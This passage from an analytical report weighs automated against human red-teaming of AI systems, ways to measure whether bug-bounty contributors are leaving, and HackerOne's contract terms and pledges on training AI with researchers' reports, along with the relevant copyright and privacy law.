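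Under a standard formula, *n* testers whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent testers. Most measurements of shared errors come from outside red-teaming. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same model on forecasting questions, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

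Different companies' models may not be much more independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. However, it defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so a surprising event pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction, and people's errors might correlate strongly too. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, and still finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes. This supports Sprague better, but it concerns test questions with fixed answers, whereas a red team gains from a single new success even if its other nine attackers fail.

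Two studies of automated attacks give mixed results. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 runs against one vulnerable system. GPT‑4o-mini, a small and now old model, took 98 different paths in 100 runs. Two paths can differ in their steps and still exploit the same flaw, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict Sprague, though it seems to. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) describes a highly tuned agent that found five real attacks in three minutes, all of one type. Three simpler agents, running for a minute each, found only three attacks, but of two types. The numbers are tiny, but they show that the attacker with the most findings may not have the most varied ones.

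Sprague is probably right about copies of one model, but it is less clear that people are the only solution. None of these studies tested that directly, which would mean setting a group of people and several automated attackers built on unrelated models against the same system, then counting the flaws that only one side found.

### Dividing the work

Someone running a programme can make a similar comparison on their own system and use it to divide the work.

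1. For each test, write down the attacker's goal, where the attacker may act, and what counts as success. If nobody can write these down, give the area to people and let them explore. Turn what they find into written tests.
2. Decide who can judge success. Use a fixed program if one can check the result. Otherwise have people judge a sample, and rely on an AI judge only where it agrees with them.
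3. Run the automated attacker first and fix what it finds. If the budget allows, use attackers built on at least two unrelated models.
4. Measure what the attacker misses in each category, using human findings that it has never seen.
5. Send people where an hour of their time prevents the most harm that the attacker would have missed.
6. Reserve part of the human budget, perhaps a fifth, for testing without a brief, and pay some people to work without AI tools.
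7. Repeat the measurement whenever the attacker or the target changes substantially.

Running the automated attacker first saves human time but takes the easiest bounties away from contributors. A programme that does this should expect claim 2 to become partly true for those contributors.

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests useful checks on the automated attacker's reports, including how often an attack works when repeated, how much it differs from known attacks, and how many false alarms experts find in a sample.

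### Testing the attacker on hidden human findings

The measurement in step 4 needs a hidden set, which is a random sample of valid human findings that the programme keeps out of the attacker's training data and notes and away from the attacker and the engineers who build it. Companies already test other software against past human decisions. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes a triage system that the company calibrated against 3,300 real reports and that agreed with people 85 per cent of the time.

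The programme has to set findings aside for testing as soon as they arrive. An Arena finding can be used to test Shade only if Gray Swan withholds it from Shade's training from the start. The programme must also keep a copy of the target from before the fix and confirm that the human attack still works on it. Dziemian and colleagues found that many successful attacks failed when they reran them on the same model.

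The attacker should then get the same starting information as the contributor and a fixed limit of several runs. OpenAI's comparison is close to this, but it gave GPT‑Red the scenario in each case, so it couldn't measure whether GPT‑Red would have come up with the scenario itself. A person decides whether the attacker found the same flaw, even if its wording differs.

Suppose a programme hides 120 findings and gets the following results, which are invented. The last column is the hours people need per finding divided by the share the attacker missed.

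| Kind of finding | Hidden | Attacker also found | Missed | Human hours per finding | Human hours per finding the attacker misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text planted in a known place | 60 | 51 | 15% | 10 | 67 |
| Attacks spread over several messages | 30 | 15 | 50% | 20 | 40 |
| Harm that takes local or specialist knowledge to see | 20 | 4 | 80% | 25 | 31 |
| Failures nobody had listed | 10 | 0 | 100% | 60 | 60 |

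The attacker found 70 of the 120 findings, or 58 per cent. If it had run first, contributors could have lost payment for up to that share of their findings, which directly measures claim 2. Testing would have missed the other 42 per cent if the people had left and nothing had replaced them, which bears on claim 5. Both figures depend on the mix of findings in the sample, so the separate rows are more useful than the total.

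People find planted text fastest, at ten hours per flaw, but looking for it is the worst use of their time once the automated attacker has run. They would then need about 67 hours to find a flaw it had missed, perhaps more, since those flaws are probably harder to find than average. Tests that need local and specialist knowledge are the best use of their time, at 31 hours per missed flaw. But if the programme judges an unlisted failure to be three times as harmful as the others, the 60 hours for open exploration in the last row are equivalent to 20, and open exploration becomes the best use.

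Small samples leave the miss rate very uncertain. Missing nine of 60 findings is consistent with a true miss rate of about 8 to 26 per cent. An attacker that finds none of ten flaws might still find more than a quarter of such flaws in the long run.

The hidden set contains only flaws that people found, but it can help estimate how many flaws both people and the attacker missed. Suppose the attacker found 90 valid flaws involving planted text, including 51 of the 60 that people found. If the two searches were independent, the attacker found about 85 per cent of all such flaws, so there are about 90 / 0.85, or 106, in total. People and the attacker together found 99, so about seven remain unfound.

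Shared blind spots make that estimate too low. Suppose 40 of the 60 findings came from contributors who used AI models and 20 from contributors who didn't, and the attacker found 38 of the first group but only 13 of the second. Judging by the second group, the attacker finds 65 per cent of flaws. The total would then be about 138, with 39 still undiscovered. Twenty findings are too few to be conclusive, but a programme can't make the comparison unless it asks contributors which AI tools they used and records the answer with each finding.

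## Measuring whether the pool of contributors is shrinking

Claim 4 was that contributors leave, withhold findings or never start. Public figures don't show this happening on a large scale, but most of them couldn't show it, because platforms publish how many reports arrive and how many people have signed up, and both can rise while experienced contributors quit. The few counts of active contributors come from ordinary software bounties, and one of those counts has risen sharply. There is hardly any usable data for AI red-teaming.

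### Who belongs to the pool

"The pool" can mean at least five groups, and a programme should count each of them over a fixed period, such as a year.

- Registered contributors have an account or have joined the platform's chat channel.
- Active contributors submitted at least one report during the period.
- Paid contributors received at least one reward.
- First-time paid contributors received their first reward from the platform.
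- Highly productive contributors are the smallest group who together supplied half of the valid findings.

People who give up rarely close their accounts, so the registered count can grow for years while fewer people do any work. If the active count holds steady but the paid count falls, people are still trying but winning less often. The number of first-time paid contributors is the closest measure of newcomers. The highly productive group matters most for testing, and it may be very small. In the Gray Swan contest of late 2025, 50 people made most of the attempts.

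These groups can differ greatly in size, as they do in HackerOne's own figures. HackerOne's *The 2021 Hacker Report* (2021) counted over a million registered hackers but described much of the community as "still exploring and learning". By 2025, HackerOne had more than two million members, according to Security Boulevard's *Bionic Hackbots Rise, Powerful Partners to Humans* (2025). Yet HackerOne's co-founder, Rice (2026), writes of hundreds of thousands of researchers in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis*. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) puts the number of skilled practitioners in the global research community in the tens of thousands.

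HackerOne's programmes paid out $81 million in the year to June 2025, or about $40 per registered member. The top 100 earners, about one member in 20,000, took $31.8 million, apparently in the same year, which would be about 39 per cent of the total. HackerOne also publishes average and median earnings but doesn't say whose earnings they cover, so readers can't divide the total by the average to work out how many people it paid.

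An account may also represent a group or an autonomous agent instead of one person. HackerOne has counted more than 560 valid reports from fully autonomous agents, and its leaderboard now ranks groups as well as individuals.

### Why more reports needn't mean more people

HackerOne is receiving a record number of reports. Lee (2026) writes in *Navigating the AI Wave* that reports in the third quarter of 2026 were 130 per cent higher than a year earlier and 22 per cent higher than in the second quarter. Growth continued even after HackerOne began requiring identity checks. In March, Rice counted 46,947 submissions, up 76 per cent from a year earlier, of which about a quarter were valid.

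Lee, who runs HackerOne's operations, writes that a rise in reports used to mean more researchers were taking part, but that the link is now less simple. He dates the change to February 2026, when AI-driven reports began to arrive in bulk. Several people may now run the same AI code scanner on the same open-source project and report the same flaw. If reports grew by 130 per cent while the average person sent three times as many as before, the number of people reporting would have fallen by 23 per cent.

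Valid reports are a better measure than submissions, and they have grown much more slowly. HackerOne (2026) counted 92,194 valid reports in the year to June 2026, up 9 per cent from about 84,900 the year before. Payouts rose 10 per cent to $89.1 million. If the surge began in February and a quarter of the extra reports were valid, the yearly total should have risen by about 30 per cent. Either many reports had not yet been assessed in June or the valid share fell after March. The second explanation would fit Lee's remark in November that the ratio of signal to noise was "improving".

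Growth in valid reports of AI flaws may almost have stopped. HackerOne reported that they rose by 210 per cent in the year to June 2025, and later reported a rise of 222 per cent over two years. If it counted the same way both times, reports grew by only about 4 per cent in the second year. A shortage of capable people could explain the slowdown, but so could harder targets or a change in how HackerOne classifies AI flaws.

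### Counts of people at work

Wordfence, a company that protects websites built with WordPress, pays bounties for flaws in WordPress add-ons and publishes a monthly count of active researchers. It doesn't define "active", but presumably means people who submitted something that month. It counted 69 in July 2025 (Wordfence, 2025) and 327 in April 2026 (Wordfence, 2026).

| Month | Submissions | Active researchers | Submissions per active researcher | Valid findings in scope | Duplicates | Most people who could have had a valid finding |
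|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 325 | 69 | 4.7 | 138 | 6% | 41 |
| December 2025 | 759 | 122 | 6.2 | 149 | 11% | 73 |
| March 2026 | 1,718 | 321 | 5.4 | 318 | 20% | 234 |
| April 2026 | 1,288 | 327 | 3.9 | 180 | 29% | 142 |

The last column is an upper limit calculated from the leaderboards. In April, for example, ten named people made 48 of the 180 valid findings. Even if 132 other people made one each of the remaining 132, only 142 people had a valid finding, so at least 185 of the 327 active researchers had none.

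Report and researcher counts can move in opposite directions, even within a month. Between March and April, submissions fell by a quarter, while Wordfence's count of active researchers rose from 321 to 327. Anyone tracking only submissions would have wrongly concluded that researchers were leaving.

The Wordfence figures count against a simple version of claim 4. Bounties per active researcher fell from about $262 in July to $113 in April, yet the number of researchers rose almost fivefold. Wordfence's bonus promotions in July explain part of that fall. AI tools probably brought in many of the newcomers. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) records that the share of reports whose authors said they had used AI rose from 16 per cent in late November 2025 to about 66 per cent in the spring.

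However, the total could rise this much even if experienced people were leaving. Only one of the five people with the most valid findings in July was in the top five in Wordfence's December report, and none was in the top five in March or April. But one of the other four won a $1,502 bounty in December with a single finding, so dropping out of the top five doesn't prove that someone left.

Google is unusual in publishing the number of people it pays. *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports more than $17 million in awards to over 700 researchers in 2025. Total awards rose by more than 40 per cent, but Google doesn't say how the number of researchers changed. About $2.9 million was awarded at four invitation-only or similar live events, so total payouts partly reflect how much Google spends on people it already knows.

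Gray Swan's figures are growing too, though each counts something different. Its first contest, in 2024, had 631 participants. In October 2026, Kahn put the Arena community at about 15,000, based on its channel on the chat service Discord. Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* advertises "23,000+ adversarial researchers". The 464 contestants of late 2025 equal about 3 per cent of the Discord figure. There were fewer of them than in the first contest, but the attacks were harder to set up, so these two numbers don't establish a trend.

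Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that the Discord number hadn't fallen but that keeping the community engaged had taken a lot of work. "If we hadn't, it definitely would be shrinking," he said. This matters for claim 4 because Gray Swan openly trains an attacker on contestants' strategies. Its community hasn't visibly collapsed as a result, but the Discord number is a poor measure of this because people who stop competing can stay in the channel. Fredrikson is well placed to know whether the pool of capable people is smaller because the work has got harder, but he has a commercial reason not to blame his company's use of their attacks.

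HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Gray Swan don't appear to have published how many people they paid in 2026, how many of those were new, or how many people they had paid before stopped earning. HackerOne surveyed 408 active researchers for its 2026 report, so the survey excluded people who had already left.

### Overlap between bug hunters and AI red-teamers

Most of these figures describe people who look for faults in ordinary software, so they are useful evidence about AI red-teaming only if the same people do both kinds of work.

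In HackerOne's 2025 survey of more than 1,820 researchers, 19 per cent named AI or language models among the things they focus on, up from 9 per cent a year earlier, while 96 per cent named web applications. The survey also found that 41 per cent were already testing AI systems as part of their work. In April 2025, Google held its first AI-only event in Tokyo for invited bug hunters, who earned over $400,000 for more than 70 reports.

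Forbes describes the Arena's members as about 15,000 security professionals, which fits Bettridge, while Kahn calls them "citizen red teamers", which fits the lawyer from Melbourne. The two reporters may have heard about different parts of the community.

The overlap is probably large for attacks on agents, which take technical skill, and smaller for jailbreaks and for harms that take local knowledge to recognise. Wordfence's growth may therefore be mildly reassuring about agent testing, but it gives almost no evidence of whether people like the lawyer are still taking part.

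Overlap also means that one group can grow by drawing people from the other. If 100 bug hunters switch to AI contests, AI red-teaming gains 100 people but the combined total stays the same. Leaderboards can't show whether this is happening, because people use different names on different sites. A platform could find out by asking everyone it pays whether they earned money from the other kind of work in the past year.

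### What normal turnover looks like

People moved between bounty programmes long before anyone trained AI on their reports. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne up to February 2016. Each flaw found made the next one harder to find, and rewards didn't rise fast enough to compensate, so contributors had reason to move to a newly launched programme. A new public one opened about every two months.

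In one study of bug bounty programmes, discoveries in a typical programme declined roughly in proportion to 1/*t*⁰·⁴, where *t* is the time since launch. A programme that received 100 valid reports in its first week would expect about 40 in its tenth week and 21 a year after launch. This drop of nearly four fifths doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has left bug hunting. Some programmes didn't follow the pattern. Twitter's discoveries stayed almost constant, and those of the social network VKontakte peaked months after launch.

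It may therefore be normal for a new AI bounty to lose most of its submissions within a year. Its contributors are lost to the pool only if they also stop working elsewhere, which a platform can check but a single company usually can't.

Maillart and colleagues also found that programmes with more contributors had disproportionately more discoveries. If that relationship holds in reverse, a programme that lost a third of its contributors would lose more than a third of its findings. But popular programmes may have had more to find, so this is only suggestive.

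The best evidence on what contributors care about comes from *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked 56 bug hunters to list everything that affected their participation, then had 159 rate the resulting 54 factors, and interviewed 24 people. Money and learning were the most important benefits, and reputation was among the least important. The worst problems involved communication, such as slow replies and disputes over how serious a flaw was.

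A programme that doesn't train automated attackers on contributors' findings can still drive people away by responding badly to their reports, and a rise in AI-written reports makes bad responses more likely. Anyone who blames such training for a loss of contributors should first check whether replies have slowed down.

The survey is a limited guide to why people quit. Akgul and colleagues first asked about reasons for leaving, but merged these with general challenges because the answers overlapped heavily. The ratings therefore measure how much something bothers people rather than how often it makes them stop. Most of the 159 participants were recruited through public reports from the first half of 2020, so the survey mostly missed hunters who had left long before. It also predates the current argument about training.

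### Following the same people from year to year

Suppose a platform receives 10,000 reports one year and 20,000 the next, but pays 1,200 people in the first year and 900 in the second. It could truthfully announce that reports had doubled, even though the number of people it paid fell by a quarter. If 120 of the 900 are new and the other 780 were all paid the year before, then 65 per cent of the first year's group stayed and 420 people dropped out.

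Whether 65 per cent is a bad result depends on how many contributors stayed in earlier years. If 65 per cent usually stay, the platform needs 420 newcomers a year to keep its numbers up, and its problem is that only 120 came. Better terms for existing contributors might then do very little. If 85 per cent usually stay, about 240 more people left than expected.

Contributors can also seem to have left when they have only been unlucky. Someone who averages one paid finding a year has about a 37 per cent chance of having none in any given year. If all 1,200 people averaged that and kept trying just as hard, only about 63 per cent would be paid again the following year. The platform should therefore check whether the missing 420 are still submitting reports before it treats them as gone.

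It should also check which people left. Suppose 60 of the original 1,200 supplied half of the valid findings. If 57 of those 60 stayed, testing might hardly suffer. If only 30 stayed, and all 60 had been equally productive, the platform would lose a quarter of its earlier supply of valid findings even if everyone else stayed.

Withholding is harder to measure because the person remains active. The platform can compare each contributor's reports with their earlier ones, for severity and for how much they differ from known attacks. If people send as many reports as before but fewer unusual ones, they may be withholding their best findings. They may also have run out of ideas, so the platform should check any work they publish elsewhere.

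### Photographers whose work became training data

The closest real-world test of whether using people's work to train AI drives them away comes from photography. In August 2020 Unsplash, a site where photographers mostly share pictures for free use, released data on 25,000 photos that anyone could use to train commercial AI. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) compares photographers whose work was in the release with those whose work wasn't.

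The first group left the site at a higher rate than usual, and those who stayed cut their uploads by about 40 per cent a month. People with professional equipment or more successful photos reacted more strongly. Photographers with several pictures in the release cut back almost twice as much as those with one. The reaction grew after the public had seen what image generators could do.

The released photos were all nature pictures that Unsplash's editors had featured, so they weren't a random sample of the site. Within that group, though, the database query picked photos in no deliberate order, which makes the comparison more convincing. Unsplash also opened its whole collection to non-commercial researchers, so the comparison group had some exposure. If those photographers minded too, the real effect was larger than measured.

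Peukert and colleagues found no matching drop in the photographers' activity on Instagram. The photographers had moved their effort away from Unsplash without giving up photography. A red-teamer who resents one platform might do the same, which would hurt that platform far more than it would hurt AI safety testing as a whole.

New uploads to Unsplash were also about 30 per cent less novel compared with its existing pictures, mainly because different people were uploading. A red-teaming programme could similarly lose its most original attackers while the total number of reports stayed steady.

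This is good evidence that training use can reduce contributions, but the effect may differ in size for red-teamers. It could be smaller because most Unsplash photographers weren't being paid, whereas a contributor who gets $5,000 for a finding has a reason to put up with terms she dislikes. It could also be larger because a red-teamer loses a fee when an automated attacker finds a flaw before she does, unlike a photographer when an AI produces a similar picture first.

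### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, is a more familiar comparison but a worse one. Activity there fell sharply after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. *Good Question!* (2026), a paper on contributions to online communities, reports that programming communities on Reddit, which have stronger social ties, had no comparable drop.

Stack Overflow lost demand for its answers because people could ask ChatGPT instead, and it would have lost some of that demand even if ChatGPT had learned nothing from the site's users. Similarly, an AI developer may buy fewer human tests because its automated attacker is good enough. This is an effect of automation and can happen even if no red-teamer feels wronged.

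The contrast with Reddit is more useful because it suggests that people who know each other may keep taking part after software can do much of what they do, although the two sites also differ in other ways. Gray Swan's work on keeping its Discord community engaged could have a similar effect, but the result doesn't show that building a community would bring back people who object to their findings being used for training.

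Results from other sites are mixed. Peukert and colleagues review Lin's 2024 study of DeviantArt, where artists published 22 per cent less after the site added an AI image generator. They also describe Huang and co-authors' study of two Asian art platforms. Activity fell on one after it introduced AI tools. On the other, which banned them, creators who stayed became more active, but those with copyright concerns became less active. A platform that restricts AI may therefore still fail to win back the people who were most upset.

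### Separating training from other causes

In 2026 a contributor might have left because a company trained on her reports, because automated attackers found flaws before she did, because AI-written reports overloaded the queue, or because rewards fell. These could all happen in the same few months, but they should affect different people at different times.

| Possible cause | Who should leave first | When |
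|---|---|---|
| Training on reports | People whose reports the new terms cover, including specialists who still earn as much as before | After the terms change or become widely known |
| Automation | People who hunt the kinds of flaw that automated attackers find | When their duplicates rise, whatever the terms |
| AI-written floods | People whose valid reports wait longest for a verdict | When the queue lengthens |
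| Pay cuts | People who hunt the flaws whose price fell | After the price table changes |

A before-and-after comparison at one company can't separate these causes. HackerOne says its AI-driven increase in volume began in February 2026, so any change in data terms that spring would have coincided with it. The usual solution is to compare a programme that changed its terms with a similar one that didn't, as Peukert and colleagues did with photographers.

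Suppose the share of contributors who stay falls from 75 to 65 per cent at a programme that starts training on reports, and from 74 to 70 per cent at one that doesn't. The drop is six points larger at the first programme, so training on reports accounts for about six points if both programmes would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That assumption is more believable if the two moved together in several earlier years. A pay cut at only one of them would ruin the comparison.

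The new terms can also affect the second programme. If news of them makes people distrust every company, some will leave the second programme too, and six points will underestimate the loss. If people move from the first programme to the second, six points is a fair estimate of what the first company lost but too high for the whole pool. A platform that hosts both programmes can check who moved.

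A randomised trial would give the clearest answer. A platform could randomly assign new contributors to two sets of terms that differ only in whether it may train on their reports, tell each person which terms apply, and count who is still active a year later. If about 65 per cent normally stay, a trial with 600 people in each group could reliably detect a difference of about seven or eight percentage points. Detecting a five-point difference would require nearly 1,400 people in each group, more than the whole pool in the example above.

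However, contributors talk to each other, and someone may leave because a friend got better terms rather than because their findings are used for training. The platform could reduce this problem by randomising when each whole programme adopts the new terms, so that everyone in a programme has the same terms at any one time. But a platform has far fewer programmes than people, so the result would be less precise.

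The cheapest method is to ask people who have stopped contributing. The first question should be open, such as "What made you stop?", because a list of possible reasons that includes training automated attackers will prompt anger about it. Later questions can cover pay, duplicate reports, slow replies, new jobs and the use of reports in training. The platform should compare the answers with its own records, since someone who blames low pay may have been earning more than at any earlier time.

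Low response rates can make the results nearly useless. If 84 of the 420 people in the example reply and half of them blame training, the true share among all 420 could be anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent, because nobody knows what the other 336 think. Phoning a random 50 of those 336 and paying them for their time would probably teach the platform more than sending all 336 another reminder.

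## Agreeing what may be done with a report

Better terms might keep contributors who object to their reports being used for training, but most would struggle to tell what their current terms allow. In 2026 HackerOne told contributors that it didn't train generative AI on their reports, but its contract allowed it to.

### The HackerOne dispute

The dispute began with Agentic PTaaS (penetration testing as a service), a HackerOne product in which AI agents attack a customer's web applications and people check the results. In the launch announcement, HackerOne described its agents as "trained and refined using proprietary exploit intelligence" from years of testing companies' systems. Much of what HackerOne knew about exploits had come from contributors, and some of them asked whether "exploit intelligence" meant their reports.

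According to SC Media's *HackerOne clarifies AI training stance amid researcher concerns*, HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, denied in February 2026 that the company trains generative AI on contributors' submissions or customers' confidential data, either itself or through third parties. She added that Hai, the company's AI system, was meant to speed up validation and rewards, not to replace the people who write the reports.

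HackerOne's technical post from launch day fits her denial fairly well. Agarwal's *The Agents Behind Hackerone Agentic PTaaS* describes a coordinating agent that assigns work to specialist agents, which log in, map the application, plan tests and try attacks. Each one proposes a step, runs a tool and records the result for the others. A general-purpose language model can do all of this without having trained on anyone's reports. The company measured its agents on public test applications, known flaws, internal benchmarks and runs alongside real customer tests, so "trained and refined" may have been marketing language for this tuning. But the internal benchmarks imitate patterns from real engagements. If an engineer built one around an old report, that report shaped the product even though no model trained on it.

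In March, HackerOne (2026) launched an automated tester for prompt injection, which made the question more pressing for people who attack AI systems. New terms followed on 11 May. At about the same time, the company promised in *Agentic PTaaS Reasoning and Context* that it doesn't use bug bounty reports to train or otherwise improve the generative models or agents behind the product. Its agents also can't read those reports during an attack unless a user supplies one, for instance to retest a fix. HackerOne repeated these promises under new product names in the August version, *H1 Continuous Testing & Agentic Pentest*.

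By then another advertisement had revived the argument. Joel Margolis, who has hunted bugs since 2017, wrote that HackerOne first advertised its Continuous Testing product as trained on "12+ years of real-world vulnerability data" and the customer's earlier bounty findings. The co-founders withdrew that claim only after contributors objected, according to the summary of his essay in *Hugging Face Technical Report, AWSHound, OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10*, from the newsletter tl;dr sec. *What Happened to HackerOne?*, a post on the personal blog The CyberSec Guru, reports a similar phrase from the page for a different product, H1 Validation. HackerOne claimed there that it refined its testing using those years of data, which needn't involve training a model.

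The critics have a decent case even if every denial is true. HackerOne owns a product that competes with contributors and holds an archive that could improve it. The newsletter tl;dr sec argues that it would be illogical for bounty platforms not to build testing agents with their own data, because agents offer better margins than independent contributors and rivals such as XBOW could otherwise overtake them. It also argues that Margolis is wrong about HackerOne's triage agent, since an off-the-shelf language model can sort reports and the jobs at risk are those of triage staff.

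Some experienced bug hunters aren't worried. One is Luke Stephens, known as Hakluke, according to tl;dr sec. He blames lower payouts on frontier models, which let anyone with a subscription find serious bugs.

No public evidence shows that HackerOne trained a generative model on contributors' reports, and its executives have denied it so often and so plainly that lying would be a serious risk for them. Their denials are weaker than they seem, though, because they leave things out.

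### What HackerOne's terms allow

The May 2026 terms changed the contributor's position in both directions.

| Clause | March 2025 | May 2026 | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.1, statistics about reports | For HackerOne's benefit | To provide, improve and develop its products | Hardly anyone |
| 8.2, licence to HackerOne | To provide its services, and to improve them within the confidentiality rules | For its business purposes, including product development | HackerOne |
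| 8.3, licence to the customer | No limit on purpose | In connection with the customer's use of HackerOne's services | Contributors |
| 10.1, artificial intelligence | No such clause | HackerOne describes its use of AI in separate documentation | HackerOne, slightly |

Under clause 8.2 of HackerOne's *Community Member Terms and Conditions* (2026), a contributor keeps ownership of her report but gives the company a free, permanent licence to use, copy and adapt it. She can't revoke the licence, and HackerOne can transfer it, for example to a company that buys the business. The clause doesn't mention training, but the licence probably covers training an automated attacker, since that is an obvious way to develop a product.

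HackerOne's *Community Member Terms and Conditions 2025* (2025) gave the company fewer rights, and only over material the contributor had made available to a customer. The new licence applies to anything she makes available through the platform, which could include a draft she never submits. HackerOne may have wanted simpler wording for a growing range of products, but widening the licence three months after denying any training was bound to look bad.

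Clause 8.3 matters more to people who test AI models, because the customer may be an AI developer. HackerOne's *Hai Security & Trust* mentions Anthropic among the customers whose AI systems its contributors have tested. Suppose a developer wants to train its own automated attacker on a jailbreak that arrived through HackerOne. The developer could argue that it runs a bounty to make its models safer and that the attacker serves the same purpose. The contributor could answer that building a new tool goes beyond using HackerOne's services. She can make that argument under the 2026 wording, but the 2025 wording would have settled the dispute in the developer's favour.

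The customer's own contract is unlikely to give her much help. In its *Customer Terms and Conditions* (2026), HackerOne disclaims any restriction on whatever rights a customer has to "use and exploit" submissions. Its promise not to train covers only itself and its suppliers.

Clause 10.1 refers contributors to the documentation website, which HackerOne can edit without amending the contract. The clause itself contains no promise about AI. HackerOne's *General Terms and Conditions* (2024) also make the written terms the entire agreement, replacing any other understanding. A contributor who sued over a broken pledge in a blog post would therefore have to argue that the pledge was part of her contract.

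Clause 3.1 of the general terms is the hardest to reconcile with the company's public position. It lets HackerOne use confidential information to improve its services, including by training AI models, as long as no unauthorised outsider sees it. The text dates from July 2024 and was still on the company's website in June 2026. HackerOne may well never have used this permission for generative AI, but a contributor who reads only her contract will find that it allows training and doesn't include a promise not to do it.

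### The limits of the no-training pledge

In *Responsible AI at HackerOne*, Singh and Prins (2026) commit the company not to train or improve generative models on customer or researcher data, but the pledge covers only data that is "confidential". Under the general terms, public information isn't confidential, so a report loses this protection when the customer and contributor agree to publish it. HackerOne may also use anonymised and aggregated information from reports without restriction. This includes "statistical and other information", which might cover a description of a technique with the names removed.

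Even an unpublished report may not count as the contributor's own confidential information. Clause 3.1 mentions HackerOne's secrets and customers' secrets, but not contributors'. The promise in the documentation avoids this problem because it covers "customer or researcher data" without the word "confidential". HackerOne could remove much of the doubt by moving that promise into the contract.

The pledge also covers only generative AI. Under HackerOne's *Customer Artificial Intelligence (AI) Terms and Conditions* (2026), the company may use customers' input to train other machine learning models, such as ones that classify or predict. HackerOne has used such models for years to classify vulnerabilities. The terms would allow it to train a model on past verdicts to predict whether a report is valid, and somebody could later use those predictions to reward an automated attacker.

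If HackerOne ever wants to train generative AI on customer input, it must ask the customer. The documentation likewise mentions only "customer permission" for training language models on confidential customer data. Neither text requires the contributor's permission. A report usually contains the contributor's ideas as well as the customer's confidential information, so a fair rule would require both to agree.

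She has no say over who processes her report either. Singh and Prins name Amazon Web Services and Anthropic as HackerOne's AI processors and rule out either company retaining data or training on it. In September, HackerOne (2026) added OpenAI's models as an opt-in feature to some of its products for finding and fixing flaws in code. Contributors could reasonably ask HackerOne to confirm that OpenAI has accepted the same rules.

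HackerOne is much stricter with companies that hunt bugs on its platform. The *Commercial Community Member (CCM) Terms and Conditions* (2026) forbid these companies to extract or analyse reports and other platform data to train AI, unless HackerOne or the programme allows it. The companies also need permission to put non-public information from the platform into outside AI tools. These terms would prohibit the harvesting of triage verdicts that Bugcrowd complained about. HackerOne has a good reason for the rules, since its archive describes flaws that customers may not have fixed. But it has reserved a right over contributors' work that it denies to its commercial members.

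A contributor who thought HackerOne had broken its word would have little to gain from suing. The general terms cap the company's liability to her at $1,000 where the law allows, require her to sue in Delaware and rule out class actions. HackerOne can also change the terms by giving notice, and contributors are treated as agreeing if they keep using the platform without objecting in writing.

### Terms at other platforms and developers

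SC Media reports that Bugcrowd and Intigriti also have policies against training AI models on contributors' data. These policies are reassuring, but they raise the same questions about which data and models they cover, whose consent they require, and whether the promise is in the contract.

Gray Swan's Arena has asked for a licence to use entries "for any purpose", which includes training an automated attacker such as Shade. For a contestant who objects to training, these terms are worse than HackerOne's, but she can find that out before she enters. On HackerOne she has to compare at least four documents, one of which isn't a contract, and decide how much to trust that one.

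A platform's pledge matters less to someone whose report goes to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, because those companies train models themselves. On HackerOne, a contributor also accepts the customer's programme policy when she submits a report, so she needs to read that too. If the policy lets the company use reports to "improve our products" or "for safety research", she should assume that this includes training. A confidentiality agreement, like the one for OpenAI's biology programme, may stop the tester from describing her attack to anyone else while leaving the company free to train on it.

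### What the law protects without a contract

Copyright gives a contributor some control over her wording but almost none over her technique, because US copyright law doesn't protect ideas, procedures or methods of operation. In the earlier example, the contributor owns the text of her report and probably any code she wrote to demonstrate the flaw, but not the discovery that an agent trusts messages resembling office notices. A developer can write its own office notices and train on those. The attack text may also be too short or too ordinary to qualify for copyright.

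She would have a stronger case if someone copied her whole report into a training set without permission. The closest precedent is *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*. Ross Intelligence built a legal search tool to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. It trained the tool on questions and answers that a contractor had written using Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. In February 2025 a federal judge in Delaware held that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and rejected its defence of fair use, the US rule that permits some unlicensed copying. He gave great weight to Ross's aim of building a competitor.

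An automated attacker similarly competes with the people who wrote its training data, and training it on paraphrased reports resembles Ross's use of rewritten headnotes. But the Third Circuit agreed in June 2025 to hear Ross's appeal, so anyone relying on the case should check what that court has done since. In the same month, two judges in California found that Anthropic's and Meta's training on books was fair use on the facts before them. These cases also concern copying without a licence, whereas a HackerOne contributor has already granted one and would first have to show that the training went beyond it.

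Unlike copyright, the law of confidence can protect a technique. In the US, an unpublished attack method may be a trade secret if it has commercial value because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. English law can protect information that someone shares in circumstances that imply secrecy. Either claim fails if the contributor sends her method to a company that owes her no duty of confidence, or if she has licensed the use she objects to. She would have to agree on confidentiality with the company before she submits the report, when she usually has no bargaining power.

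European privacy law may offer red-teamers more protection. HackerOne's *Privacy Policy* (2026) defines account data to include the content people provide while using its services. The policy allows machine learning on this data to develop new products and improve existing ones, on the legal basis of "legitimate interests". Where a company relies on that basis, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to object. The company must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons to continue.

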